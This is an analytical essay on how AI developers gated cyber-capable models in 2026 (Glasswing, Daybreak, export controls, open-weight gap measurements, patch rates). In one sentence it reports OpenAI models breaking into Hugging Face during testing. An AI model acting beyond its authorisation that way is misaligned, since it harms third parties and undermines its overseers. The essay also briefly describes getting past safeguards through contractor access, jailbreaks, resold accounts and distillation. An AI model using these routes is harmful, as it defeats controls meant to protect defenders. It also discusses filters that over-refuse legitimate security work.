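Filters apply mainly to people who have never applied for special access. A filter is usually a separate AI model, called a classifier, that checks requests or answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic used filters to block dual-use security work in Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, so that it could offer the model to the general public. Filters also obstruct honest users. By August 2026, many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

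Monitoring is meant to catch approved users who misuse their access and people using stolen accounts. A request to test a login page means little unless it is part of an alarming pattern, such as a hundred requests in one night against unrelated hospitals. The developer has to keep records to see such patterns, so Anthropic normally requires everyone in its programme to accept data retention. Defenders have good reason to object, because the records may describe unfixed flaws in their networks. Anthropic exempts some organisations for internal work and plans to let others keep the data in cloud storage they control.

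The last control is to run the model as a service and give users only its results. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can then steer the model. The company's Claude Security product uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask the model for an exploit. This removes much of the danger, but an attacker could still submit a copy of an open-source program that thousands of organisations run and learn where it is weak.

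### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with members it had chosen, much as in the framework's scheme for major software makers. Besides the technology giants, the launch partners included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) the model reads and $125 per million it writes.

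On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, for a total of roughly 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the common factor was how much harm an attack on a member's code could do. For most of the new members, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members worked in fields that the first group had largely missed, such as water, power, healthcare and communications, and many supplied software that other organisations depend on. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

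The utility in the worked example would not have qualified under this criterion, though the maker of its control software might have. Choosing suppliers is efficient because a single repair can protect thousands of customers. But this approach does not protect software that only one organisation uses, or customers who are slow to install the repair.

Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. By that estimate, Glasswing had reached at most one in a thousand of them. The company said it could not yet open Mythos to everyone because its safeguards were not strong and precise enough, and it knew of no other developer whose safeguards were. In August it began offering the model's results through Claude Security and announced that other companies' defensive products would soon offer them too. It also set aside $35 million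 in credits for groups that help secure open-source software.

Since 6 October, organisations and individuals have been able to apply for direct access to Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program, which previously covered only less capable models. Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the highest of the program's three tiers. The lowest tier is meant for most defenders, including most operators of critical infrastructure. Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data.

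### Daybreak

OpenAI took applications from the start and admitted individuals as well as organisations. In June 2026 it argued that advanced defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". The same month it began letting approved security companies use its models in the products and services they sell. Until then, approved organisations had mostly used the models on systems they owned or had permission to test, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* lists IBM, Accenture and the security firm NCC Group among the partners. Their customers receive the service, but only the partner can use the underlying model.

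In August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. Blue gives defenders GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without the public version's filters. Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with further training in security work and fewer refusals.

OpenAI tested how often each version would respond to advanced requests, such as one for a way round a login system. The public version of Sol completed 1.5% of them, Sol with Blue access 2.0% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Blue access made so little difference because it removes only the external filters, while Sol's training still leads it to refuse. OpenAI chose requests close to attack techniques, so the results are weak evidence of how Sol handles the code review and malware analysis that Blue is meant for. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* therefore misreads the 1.5% as showing that Sol refuses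 nearly everything defenders usually ask, including code analysis. The test also measures whether a model answers more than how good the answer is.

The two models are closer in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol in one test of turning known flaws into exploits and in another of finding serious new flaws. It did worse when OpenAI asked both models to find vulnerabilities and write them up, apparently because its reports sometimes lacked detail. Sol also did best in a harder exploit test with a standard limit on the number of steps. A defender who moves from Blue to Red therefore gains some specialist ability, but mainly gets a model that refuses less of the work.

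OpenAI became more restrictive as its models improved. On 1 September it rated its next model, Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but kept its strongest security features for a small group of testers. It warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to security, and acknowledged that the limits would prevent some useful defensive work.

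The safeguards were also meant to stop Astra from taking unauthorised actions on its own. This had become a practical concern because OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Vetting users doesn't solve that problem, since a model can exceed its instructions even when an honest tester is running it. OpenAI trained its next security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to stay within the limits that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. It announced the model on 5 November and rated it Critical too. OpenAI initially limited access to selected customers among those approved for its Daybreak Red tier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026).

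By late 2026 the two companies' programmes had become much more alike:

| Tier | Main permitted work | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits | Organisations only, up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only, up to 25 users |
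| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, reviewing code, testing patches | Organisations and individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced flaw research, testing exploits | Organisations and individuals, with separate approval |

### Who decides, and who waits

The developers make most of these decisions themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power in an industry where companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. A security company without access to the best model may now lose customers to one that has it. Anthropic also sells its own scanning product, so it can end up vetting a competitor. The 2025 framework anticipated this conflict of interest and suggested that an outside body could vet applicants. In April Anthropic wrote that an independent organisation might eventually be the best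 home for large security projects like Glasswing, but in October it was still handling applications itself. Rejected organisations can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

The US government also influences who gets access. Anthropic reviews every application for its highest tier with the government, and consulted it before expanding Glasswing. In 2026, according to Anthropic, the government used an export control order to halt access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although by October the company was offering Mythos 5.1 to approved users. OpenAI has partnerships with EU institutions and with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea. A hospital in a country outside these arrangements may run the same software as an American hospital but has to rely more on others to fix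 it.

Independent open-source maintainers are a harder case, because large companies depend on their code. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, a post on a developer's personal blog, that identity checks favour companies able to pay for the highest level of access, while maintainers receive the reports that the companies' new tools produce. This criticism is fair for GPT-6 Cyber's first release, which went to security teams at companies such as Mozilla and Cisco, but less so for the lower tiers. Maintainers can apply to Anthropic's Defense Access as individuals, and the company aims to decide within two days. OpenAI helps to pay for Patch the Planet, which helps maintainers deal with flaws that AI has found.

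Other exclusions have more ordinary causes. Anthropic doesn't offer its programme on free accounts. Most customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock can't join yet because Bedrock doesn't support the human review of safety warnings that the programme requires. Applications for Red Team Access were taking longer than the intended two weeks because of high demand.

Small organisations may lack staff more than permission to use powerful models. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* offers $1 billion in subsidised access, along with training and technical help. *Daybreak* directs this support to local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and non-profits. This offer is the most relevant to the utility in the worked example. Staff must still review patches and install them when disruption would be low, so a town with one computer specialist may find the training and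 technical help more useful than the subsidised access.

### Toxins and tiered data

Researchers have used a similar approach for dangerous data in biology. Companies that make DNA to order usually compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers tested whether AI could defeat this screening. The team used protein-design tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 toxins and other harmful proteins. The new sequences looked different from the originals, and many passed the screening programs. Some might have kept their harmful function, but the team worked only on computers, so nobody knows how many. The researchers then worked privately with the programs' makers to improve detection, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to remain harmful.

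The sequences could help others improve screening or evade it. The researchers published their general findings but left the sensitive data and code with IBBIS, an international non-profit concerned with biological safety. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is, and checks who applicants are and why they want it. Approved users must sign an agreement, which includes a promise of confidentiality, before they receive anything. The arrangement provides for lifting the restrictions once the danger has passed, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

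Anthropic and OpenAI can watch how people use their models and close accounts. IBBIS can't do either once it has sent someone a file, so it has to rely much more on choosing the right people. One advantage it has over the AI companies is that it doesn't sell DNA or screening software, so it has no commercial interest in whom it approves.

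## How long do access controls keep adversaries out?

Access controls give defenders a head start, which is the time between their first use of a capability and adversaries' access to an equal one. It ends when somebody gets past the controls or a rival developer offers an equal model to anyone who wants it, whichever happens first. A developer can make breaches rarer by vetting users and guarding its computers, but it has little control over when rivals catch up.

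### Unauthorised users

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private online chat got access to it without permission. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account, published later that month. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. That person's access, together with leaked information about Anthropic's usual practices, helped the group work out where the model was. The group had used the model continuously since 7 April and still had access when Bloomberg published its report. According to Bloomberg, the group had not used it for cyberattacks.

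Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning a contractor's systems. The other details come from Bloomberg's reporting. Nothing in that reporting suggests that the group copied the model's trained parameters, so Anthropic could end the group's access by closing the route it had used. If the group had copied the parameters, it could have kept using the model.

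David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Any programme that grows faces this problem, since each new member brings its own staff and contractors. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model if a random chat group did. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports no evidence for this, but a spy agency with access would be unlikely to tell a journalist.

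An adversary can also get in on someone else's approval, by buying an account from a person who passed the checks, using a stolen key, or going through a reseller that sends many people's requests through one account. Resellers make monitoring much harder because the developer sees a single busy customer and can't easily tell which requests belong together. Keys that expire within a week and physical login devices make accounts harder to resell, but they don't stop an approved user from running requests for someone else.

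### The June 2026 export controls

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and its filtered public counterpart, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality (ITPro, *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*), and it shut off both models for everyone the same day.

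The government cited national security. It feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or get round their safeguards, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Somebody had reported such a weakness. The concern makes sense because safeguards were the main thing separating Fable, which anyone could use, from Mythos, which Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release. A reliable way round them would have given Mythos-level capabilities to anyone with an account, including people working for hostile states. The government also had reason to act before an attack, because restricting a model afterwards can't undo a theft of data. It also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

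Anthropic thought the decision was a misunderstanding. According to *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), a summary of its statement, the company had reviewed the technique and found that it did not defeat the safeguards in general and had revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other publicly available models could also have found. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

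Anthropic and the government were partly answering different questions. Anthropic was describing the reported technique, and if its description was accurate, withdrawing the models over that technique alone did little for security. The government also had to consider unreported ones. But that concern applies to every capable model with safeguards, which was Anthropic's point about the rest of the industry.

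On about 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had spent the previous two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic tightened its safeguards and promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. The changes also disadvantaged honest users, because Fable now routed some routine coding and debugging tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8 (RANE, 2026).

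For most of those 18 days, the directive gave defenders no head start, because it kept both them and adversaries away from the two models. That changed only in the last few days, when selected American organisations had access to Mythos 5 while everyone else waited.

### Copying by distillation

A rival that can't access a model's parameters may still be able to copy some of its abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Distillation requires only ordinary access to the model but many queries, so resold and disguised accounts are useful.

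The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, of using Fable's best outputs to improve Kimi K3. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips that US export controls cover. If both allegations are true, it would be hard to say how much each contributed to Kimi K3.

Stricter checks on accounts should lengthen the defenders' head start considerably if distillation is the main reason Chinese models have improved. They would slow Chinese companies only a little if the improvement came more from the companies' own research, engineers and computing power.

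Fable 5 probably deserves limited credit for Kimi K3, because it was available for about three days in June and two weeks in July before Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. A company could collect many answers in that time, but would have had to add them to a model that was already largely finished. Earlier Claude models had been available for much longer.

### How AISI measures the gap

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose parameters stay with the developer. It gives an open-weight model a set of hacking tasks, finds an earlier closed model that did about as well, and counts the months between their releases. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months. The gap was 6 to 10 months in unpublished tests of open-weight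 models released between January and September 2025.

The July estimate comes from two types of test. One was a set of 70 separate tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, working out what a compiled program does, and cryptography. The easiest suited a data analyst with little knowledge of security, while the hardest usually needed someone with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

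The other test used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI reported one range, The Last Ones, in detail. It imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models even then. The upper figure of 7 months therefore applies to the best open-weight model, and others can be further behind.

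AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has fewer of them. When an attack stalls, it also can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. AISI thinks its results slightly underestimate the open-weight models because it did not tune its setup for them. An attacker with one model and plenty of time might well do that tuning.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker who expects most attempts to fail can make many more at the lower prices, though attempts with V4-Pro are also weaker. AISI used other hosting companies, so the actual computing cost may differ.

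V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI was still able to complete the evaluation. More frequent refusals would offer limited protection once a model's weights were public, because people who have the weights can often remove the refusal training.

### Other measurements

The research group Epoch AI combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index, according to its analysis of Mythos Preview. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on this index, scored at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

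This gap is longer than the one in general ability. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by an average of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. An estimate of the defenders' head start based on general rankings would probably be too short.

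Some tests also make models look closer in ability than they are, because two models that both get nearly every question right can still differ widely on harder work. Epoch AI thinks this happened with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In late April 2026, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) took this as a sign that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. Newer, harder benchmarks later showed that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. GPT-5.5 did give adversaries a second model to try to access, but it is a closed model, so OpenAI could still monitor its users and close their accounts.

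The gap can also vary a good deal between skills, as Kimi K3 showed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's testing centre, found that the model completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, against 28.5 for the best American models. When asked to develop exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses. The leading models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

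The security company Irregular got a more favourable result for Kimi K3 on a different test, its own CyScenarioBench. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero on it at the end of 2025. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that closed models began to solve some of the scenarios in early 2026 and that Kimi K3 did so that summer. That suggests a gap of roughly half a year on long attacks, but solving a first scenario doesn't mean a model has caught up on the rest.

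The Decoder suggests a possible link between Kimi K3's weak exploit results and the distillation charge. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks, perhaps because Moonshot had trained it mostly on Claude's answers about subjects such as general knowledge and programming. Fable's filters block much security work, so a company copying it would have got few useful answers about exploits. If so, the filters slowed the copying of the most dangerous skills even though Fable was public. This is a reasonable guess, but Kimi K3 could also be weak at exploits because Moonshot had worked on other things.

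### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. The company said it had cut hacking data before publishing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). In December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on the institute's three new ranges, which had stronger defences than the older ones.

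*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models had the same tools and worked in networks with no internet connection. AISI turned off Mythos 5's safeguards, so the test compared what the models could do rather than what their developers would allow. AISI tested Kimi as Moonshot offered it, through the company's own service.

| Range | Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
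|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Small company with basic protections; the attacker starts inside | Completed 3 of 10 attempts; average step 20 of 23 | Completed 2 of 10; average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Patched machines and restricted accounts; the attacker starts outside with no passwords | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed none; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | No planted weaknesses and no known way to break in | Completed none of 12 | Completed none of 12 |

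Kimi completed one or two more attempts than Mythos 5, but there were too few attempts to show that it is better. The test could also have missed a modest advantage for Mythos 5. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to alter it. Each successful run cost about $42.

Moonshot's cut to the hacking data evidently did not prevent any of this, at least in the version AISI tested. This may be because attacking a network depends heavily on general skills, such as planning, coding and recovering from mistakes. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview became good at security work through general training, so a developer that removes only material about hacking may leave much of the ability in place.

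The ranges leave out much of what an attacker would meet in a real company. Nobody monitored the networks or responded to attacks, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had deliberately planted a route through both Doing Life networks. None of the ranges included cloud services, which many organisations depend on. A model that breaks into a simulated network in three of ten attempts might do considerably worse against a company with competent security staff, but it could still do well against the many organisations that don't monitor their networks at night.

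AISI also didn't test exploit development, where Kimi K3 had been far behind in July, but there is other evidence that open-weight models are improving at it. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The model had the fixes to work from, so this doesn't show that it could have found the flaws itself. Still, turning Firefox flaws into exploits was one of Mythos Preview's clearest advantages in April.

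By the time Kimi caught up with Mythos 5, the best closed models had advanced further. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardest range. Neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could complete the Zero Energy range, but the Astra models solved it in every run they finished. According to Faisal, AISI thinks open-weight models are likely to reach that level during 2027.

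### From the gap to a head start

The gap between two release dates can understate a head start. Faisal counts about four and a half months from Mythos 5 to the October release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Moonshot could still monitor its users and refuse requests until it published the weights in November, between five and six months after Mythos 5.

The head start also depends on when a defender got access. The first members of Project Glasswing began using Mythos Preview on 7 April, about seven to eight months before Kimi's weights came out. Counting that whole period as a head start assumes that Mythos 5 is at least as good as Mythos Preview at attacking networks, which seems likely. The organisations that joined in early June had five to six months. A security team that first applied for direct access to Mythos on 6 October had less than two months before anyone could download a model that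 did as well on AISI's ranges.

None of these figures applies to an adversary with better sources than the open market. The people who gained access to Mythos Preview on launch day had help from one contractor, and an intelligence service could try the same method. A state might also use a model that a domestic company has finished but not yet released. The published measurements don't rule out that such an adversary could get an equally capable model within weeks, or have one from the first day.

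The evidence from 2026 supports a head start of about four to eight months for the first defenders to get access over adversaries who have to wait for an open-weight model, with six months a reasonable middle estimate. The head start could be longer for exploit development, where open-weight models were furthest behind in the July tests. AISI is unsure whether the gap will grow or shrink. Its measurements can't settle that because they show only how long open-weight models took to match closed models that already existed.

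## Does restricting a model protect more people than releasing it?

Project Glasswing gave its first members a head start of roughly four to eight months over adversaries who had to wait for an open-weight model. The value of that time depends on how many flaws defenders fixed. Anthropic's counts for open-source software are the best public record of those fixes, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without disclosing it.

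### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 patches

By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic reported 23,019 suspected flaws. The model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical, the two most serious grades. Security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real flaws and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical. If the unchecked flaws were confirmed at the same rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be high or critical.

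Anthropic had told maintainers about only 530 serious flaws, including some passed on unchecked at the maintainers' request. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or 14%.

The numbers fall steeply because people have to do most of the work that follows the search. Someone reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, looks for an existing fix and writes a report. The maintainer then designs a patch, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

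Organisations fixed flaws much faster when they searched their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that it found in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. Most open-source fixes, by contrast, depend on volunteers who first have to receive and assess an outsider's report.

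The May count also came too early to show how much the maintainers would fix. Most were still within the 90 days that Anthropic gave them before publishing a flaw, and some had probably released patches without announcing them. To compare May fairly with later figures, we need the May totals for flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026) copied these from Anthropic's dashboard to a security mailing list, in a post titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard on 2 November.

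| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without a patch tripled, because Anthropic added more than six reports for every new patch. Some of the 4,458 are probably not real flaws, since most reports went to maintainers without an outside check. Many users may not have installed the patches for the 629 patched flaws.

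### How useful were the reports?

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower total of 217 fixes. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, traces the difference to Anthropic's own records. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The 629 figure is the better measure of repair because it includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch, whether or not they replied.

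VulnCheck also cites some 1,650 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates therefore show that Anthropic overcounted its discoveries, and they are little evidence that outsiders are finding the same flaws.

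VulnCheck's criticism is stronger on quality. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure of 94.2% valid findings, which covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed. That figure also includes real bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Severity ratings were also a problem, as KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

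Each weak report takes up a maintainer's time. KIberblick's small scanning project checks every finding and supplies proof before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. That rate is much higher than Anthropic's, though tens of thousands of findings would be hard to check so carefully. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that human checking is the limiting factor. The service scans open-source projects for free and sends the findings directly to maintainers who sign up, which moves some of the checking to them.

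Anthropic has also concluded that flaws no longer stay secret for long, because different people are increasingly finding the same ones. It says that waiting longer to publish therefore protects users less. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. The policy allows more time for software that is hard to update. For other software, the change makes sense only if maintainers can patch faster, and the November figures give little sign that they can.

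### A simple model of the head start

The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders repair flaws. As an illustration, suppose defenders get the model L months before adversaries catch up, and patches reach users an average of τ (tau) months after defenders get it. If every open flaw has the same chance of closing each month, the share still open when adversaries catch up is e^(−L/τ), where e is about 2.718.

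If the head start is five months and patches take three months on average, 19% of the flaws are still open when adversaries catch up. If patches take ten months, 61% are open. The open share depends only on the ratio of the head start to the average patch time, so halving the ten-month patch time or doubling the head start would each reduce it to 37%. Developers have little control over when rivals catch up, but they can pay people to repair software.

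The calculation assumes that defenders know about every flaw on the first day, but they find flaws throughout the head start. A flaw found in the fourth month leaves them only a month to fix it. By November, more than 31,000 of the flaws Anthropic suspected had not had an outside review.

The assumption of a steady monthly chance is also too optimistic, because some devices never receive updates. If 20% of the flaws never close and the rest take three months on average, 35% are still open after five months instead of 19%, and no head start can bring the share below 20%. Users can remain exposed even after installing a patch. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that the Alpine Linux project updated its GitLab server, then learned after an attempted break-in that a related flaw in Ruby, the language GitLab runs on, was still open.

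Adversaries don't all catch up at the same time, either. A published patch can reveal the flaw to an attacker with a weaker model long before the head start ends, so a burst of patching creates new danger for people who update slowly. The formula also gives every flaw equal weight, although one flaw in software that runs much of the web can matter more than a thousand in programs few people use.

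### Was Mythos as dangerous as Anthropic thought?

Restricting a model has little value if the model adds little to what attackers already have. In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about finding flaws than about exploiting them.

It judged Mythos Preview a clear advance in developing exploits. On Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of that trend. Some early comparisons made the two models look equal because the testers used an older, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

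The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 large software organisations, the number of serious published flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Glasswing's credits had probably also increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos, though recognising a flaw is easier than searching a whole program for one. In curl, which other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw.

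Epoch AI thought Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws were that it raised fewer false alarms and better identified which flaws mattered. Defenders outside Glasswing could already find many flaws with public models, so they lost less by being excluded than the publicity implied. Attackers would have gained more from Mythos, because they need to turn flaws into working exploits and most defenders don't.

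### Restriction and release

The case for restriction starts with the fact that defenders need time to patch, while attackers may need only the model. Withholding a model too cautiously is also easier to correct than publishing its weights too early, because a developer can release the model later but can't recall published weights.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues the opposite in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He says defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so they have less to gain. They can also use open-weight models a few months behind the best, with the safety training removed. Saxe would make the strongest closed models widely available and have their developers watch for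 abuse and respond quickly.

Having more defenders helps when each has something of its own to repair. If a million companies had a strong model, each could check its own passwords, firewall settings and private programs. But they could do little to speed up a patch for a shared program whose few maintainers have to approve every change, and they might send those maintainers thousands more reports. Saxe's list of urgent work is mostly jobs companies can do themselves, such as closing exposed management pages and removing old software. Many of these jobs don't need the strongest model, as the attacks on poorly protected firewalls showed.

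Saxe also expects attackers to avoid closed models because the developers monitor them. The record is mixed. The firewall attacker relied on commercial AI services and the state-sponsored group of 2025 used Claude, but the Cairn operators used Chinese models. Monitoring let Anthropic stop the 2025 group, but only after several break-ins. A supporter of restriction can reasonably reply that an attacker who needs one exploit may be finished before anyone closes the account. Saxe can answer that the same attacker will soon have an open-weight model, which doesn't require an account.

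Saxe also argues for open weights because, if American companies stop publishing strong models, much of the democratic world may run Chinese ones, which would execute commands on important servers. Saxe thinks this danger outweighs the help that American open models would give attackers. The concern is serious, but it doesn't require publishing a model's full hacking ability on the day it is ready, because an American company could publish a somewhat older model that is still good enough to compete for most ordinary work.

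### The people left out

Restriction also disadvantages defenders without access to the model. Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* asks defenders to coordinate with organisations below the "cyber poverty line", security expert Wendy Nather's term for those that can't afford adequate protection. If an adversary gets an equally capable model early, these organisations face that adversary without the tools that larger ones have had for months.

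The model above can be extended to include them by assuming that the admitted defenders cover software containing half of all flaws, and that the other half gets no attention until the restriction ends. The five-month head start and three-month average repair stay the same. The figures below show how long the average flaw stays open once adversaries have the AI model.

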